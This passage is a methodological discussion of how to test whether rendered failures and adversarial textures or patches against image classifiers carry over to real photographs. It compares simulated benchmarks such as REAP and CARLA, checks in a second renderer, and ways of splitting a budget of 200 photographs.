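Random views are easy to recover in principle. The experimenter draws the camera positions by computer before the session, then sets each one with a turntable and a tripod. This is much slower than walking round the object. To spread the views evenly over a sphere, one draws the direction around the object uniformly and calculates the elevation from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

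$$\theta = \arcsin(2u - 1).$$

Sampling the elevation angle uniformly would put a third of the views within 30° of directly above or below, although those regions cover only 13% of the sphere. Photographs meant for comparison with existing renders should use the same viewpoint distribution as the renders.

A real mug needs support to be photographed in some of the positions a render can show, such as hanging in the air at an angle. A thin rod or thread can hold a light object, but it shows in the picture, and editing it out introduces a digital alteration that the photograph was supposed to avoid. A sheet of glass allows views from below but adds reflections. Laying the mug on a plain sheet and photographing it from above makes the sheet look like a wall behind it. The mug can then point in any direction within the picture, as long as the lamps are moved to match.

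When a scene is heavy or dangerous, the experimenter can use a scale model or search only realistic poses, as Leclerc and colleagues did. The second option leaves the strangest poses untested.

### Simulated benchmarks or photographs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) argue in *REAP* that physical tests are a poor way to compare attacks. They say the usual handful of photographs is too small a sample for statistical conclusions, and that results from different papers aren't comparable because the angles, distances, lighting and sometimes the printers differ. In their view, such tests show that an attack can work but don't measure how well.

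Lian and colleagues therefore moved the comparison into the CARLA driving simulator. They collected 23 attacks on detectors of vehicles, people and traffic signs. In the main experiments, they rendered 7,200 images for each attack, always using the same combinations of object, weather, camera position and location. As controls, they rendered the same scenes with ordinary surfaces and with random noise. Photographing that many views for 20 attacks, at one a minute, would take 2,400 hours, not counting time spent waiting for the right weather.

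In the aligned scenes, some vehicle attacks, such as *ACTIVE*, removed more than 70% of a detector's recall, while others removed less than 20%. Most worked poorly against the newest of the 48 detectors. The attacks were also less effective than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues attribute this to stronger detectors and a wider range of conditions.

The simulator may be a third reason. The *FCA* camouflage lost most of its effect when CARLA added reflections to the car's body, so a low score in CARLA can mean a texture works poorly on shiny simulated paint. Some of the camouflages were also designed using CARLA images, which could give them an advantage over attacks designed elsewhere.

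Hingun and colleagues simulate much less. Their benchmark consists of 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs, and only the patch is digital. A program finds four points on each sign and uses them to tilt and scale the patch to match. It then adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast with

$$P_{relit} = \alpha P + \beta,$$

where $P$ is a colour value in the patch. The two constants come from the sign's own pixels. If a fifth of the sign's pixel values are below 0.2 and a fifth are above 0.6, then $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Black in the patch becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.6.

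To test this, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, each with and without a printed patch, then drew the patch digitally onto the picture without one. The digital patch's corners were off by an average of 1.13 with the full perspective adjustment and 1.72 when the patch was only moved and scaled. These errors measure how similar the pictures are, but a detector might still respond differently to two similar pictures, so comparing its outputs on each pair is more relevant. The formula also treats red, green and blue the same way across the whole patch, so it can't reproduce the tint of evening light or a reflection across one corner.

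On this benchmark, existing patches failed on most images, although attacks in simpler tests often succeed nearly every time. Success on synthetic versions of the benchmark was only weakly correlated with success on the full one. Hingun and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust simple simulations. Their own simulation also calls for some caution, because printing a digital patch could change the results again.

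The case for photographs is that they include physical effects a simulator can miss. Athalye and colleagues write that one can't capture the true range of physical conditions without modelling all physical phenomena perfectly. Hingun and colleagues themselves call real-world experiments the most accurate approach. Lian and colleagues list the uncontrollable losses from printing and photographing a pattern among their reasons for using a simulator, but anyone who wants to know whether a pattern works in reality needs to measure those losses.

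Tests by Lou and colleagues also give direct evidence that simulated scores can mislead. Three camouflages had nearly equal simulated scores but very different scores when printed. Each printed score came from a single model car, so part of the difference may be due to the print, and the physical ranking is uncertain too.

A shared set of photographs solves part of the problem. Hingun and colleagues mention APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of real scenes with printed patches, which lets researchers test detectors on the same pictures. Testing a new patch still requires new photographs.

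A simulated benchmark is more practical than physical replication for comparing many attacks or detectors under equal conditions, especially if someone photographs a random sample of its scenes to check the scores. But no number of renders can show whether a particular rendered failure also occurs in a photograph.

### A second renderer as an intermediate check

Before paying for prints or a studio, an experimenter can load the same object into a different renderer. Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, measured how much of an attack survives this. They optimised textures for ten objects in PyTorch3D, a renderer with a simple model of light, and then loaded them into Unity, a game engine that also simulates how smooth and metallic a surface is. They rendered each object from 60 viewpoints and calculated the share of the classifier's original accuracy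 that the attack removed:

$$A_{drop} = \frac{A_{before} - A_{after}}{A_{before}}.$$

They repeated this with three limits on how much the texture could change.

| Classifier | Average drop in PyTorch3D | Average drop in Unity |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 97% to 98% | 59% to 64% |
| Inception-v3 | 89% to 99% | 31% to 38% |

More than half of the effect on Inception-v3 disappeared without any printing. Loosening the limit on pattern strength tenfold raised the accuracy drop in Unity only from 31% to 38%. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between objects. Inception-v3's accuracy on one object in Unity fell to zero, while another object became slightly easier to recognise.

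These losses are probably larger than those between two good renderers, because PyTorch3D leaves out much of what Unity simulates. Meloni and colleagues chose the pair partly for that difference. They took no photographs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the objects that failed in Unity would also fail in reality. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, whose printed objects lost about as much on unfamiliar classifiers as their simulated objects did in a second renderer.

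The check takes some extra work. Meloni and colleagues had to write a program to convert the objects between file formats. When Alcorn and colleagues used two renderers, the same lighting values produced different-looking light, so they adjusted the second renderer by eye and still couldn't match the two exactly.

If a failure persists after switching to a second renderer, a quirk of the first is unlikely to be the cause. But both renderers use the same mesh and texture, so any flaws in the 3D model carry over, and neither image comes from a real camera. If the failure disappears, it may have depended on the first renderer or been a borderline case.

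Checking failures in a second renderer can still reduce the number to photograph. Suppose 60 of 100 rendered failures would reappear in photographs. If the second renderer reproduces 80% of those 60 and 40% of the other 40, 64 candidates remain, and 48 of them would reappear. The reappearance rate rises from 60% to 75%, but the check has discarded 12 failures that would also have reappeared. The 75% applies only to failures that occur in both renderers, so an experimenter who wants the rate for the original search has to photograph some of the discarded cases too.

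### Dividing 200 photographs

Suppose an experimenter can afford 200 photographs and wants to know whether rendered failures of ordinary objects reappear. A reasonable division is 20 objects with ten photographs each:

| Use | Per object | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes whose renders failed | 4 | 80 |
| Scenes whose renders were classified correctly | 4 | 80 |
| Repeat of one failed scene | 1 | 20 |
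| Repeat of one correct scene | 1 | 20 |

The number of objects is a compromise. Suppose 64 of the 80 failures (80%) reappear, and about a third of the variation lies between objects, as it did for the simulated textures of Athalye and colleagues. That share is only a guess for ordinary objects. The table shows the approximate 95% interval for different ways of dividing the 80 photographs among objects.

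| Objects | Failed scenes per object | Photographs after allowing for similarity | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 13 | 53% to 93% |
| 10 | 8 | 24 | 60% to 91% |
| 20 | 4 | 40 | 65% to 90% |
| 40 | 2 | 60 | 68% to 88% |

Increasing the number of objects from 5 to 20 narrows the interval considerably, but going from 20 to 40 narrows it much less and doubles the work of finding and scanning objects.

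The experimenter should draw scenes at random from all the failures and all the correct renders of each object, instead of picking the most striking ones. The experimenter should also keep borderline cases, identified by re-rendering, in the sample and mark them as borderline, because removing them would raise the reappearance rate.

The photographer shouldn't know which renders failed, since it is tempting to keep adjusting an object until the expected result appears. Leclerc and colleagues' app loads scenes by number, so the photographer could work through a shuffled list. Someone should also accept or reject each photograph based on its alignment before running the classifier on it.

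For a repeat, the photographer should clear the scene and set it up again, preferably on another day. Taking two photographs of the same set-up would measure only the camera's variation and miss errors in pose and lighting. If the classifier's result switches between right and wrong in 4 of the 40 repeats, two photographs of the same scene disagree about 10% of the time. A 12% disagreement between renders and photographs would then be hard to distinguish from the disagreement between two photographs.

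With this plan, the experimenter would usually detect a difference of about 30 percentage points between the two groups of photographs in failure rate, and would usually miss one of 10 points. Failure rates of 80% against 10%, for example, would be strong evidence that a failed render helps predict a failed photograph for this classifier, camera and room. They wouldn't identify the cause of the failures, and the rate for each object would be based on only four scenes.

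The plan also couldn't show that rendering finds most real failures. Even if the classifier correctly labeled all 80 photographs of scenes it had labeled correctly in renders, and those were 80 independent scenes, its true failure rate on photographs of such scenes could still be as high as 3.7%. If only 1% of all renders fail and 80% of those failures reappear in photographs, rendering might find as few as 18% of the real failures. For a classifier that rarely fails, more of the budget would have to go to scenes that it labels correctly in renders.

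The photographs should be divided differently for optimised textures, because nearly all of their renders fail and control prints have to replace the correct renders. The experimenter could print ten textures, each on a different object, and take 120 photographs, one from each of 12 randomly drawn views per print. Ten control prints, each photographed from six of the same views, would use another 60. The last 20 could cover second copies of two optimised prints, with ten views of each. The experimenter should also render each optimised texture from its 12 views to calculate the loss from printing for each object, which wasn't possible for the turtle or the baseball. This plan requires 22 prints. The two second copies would reveal only large differences between prints of the same file.
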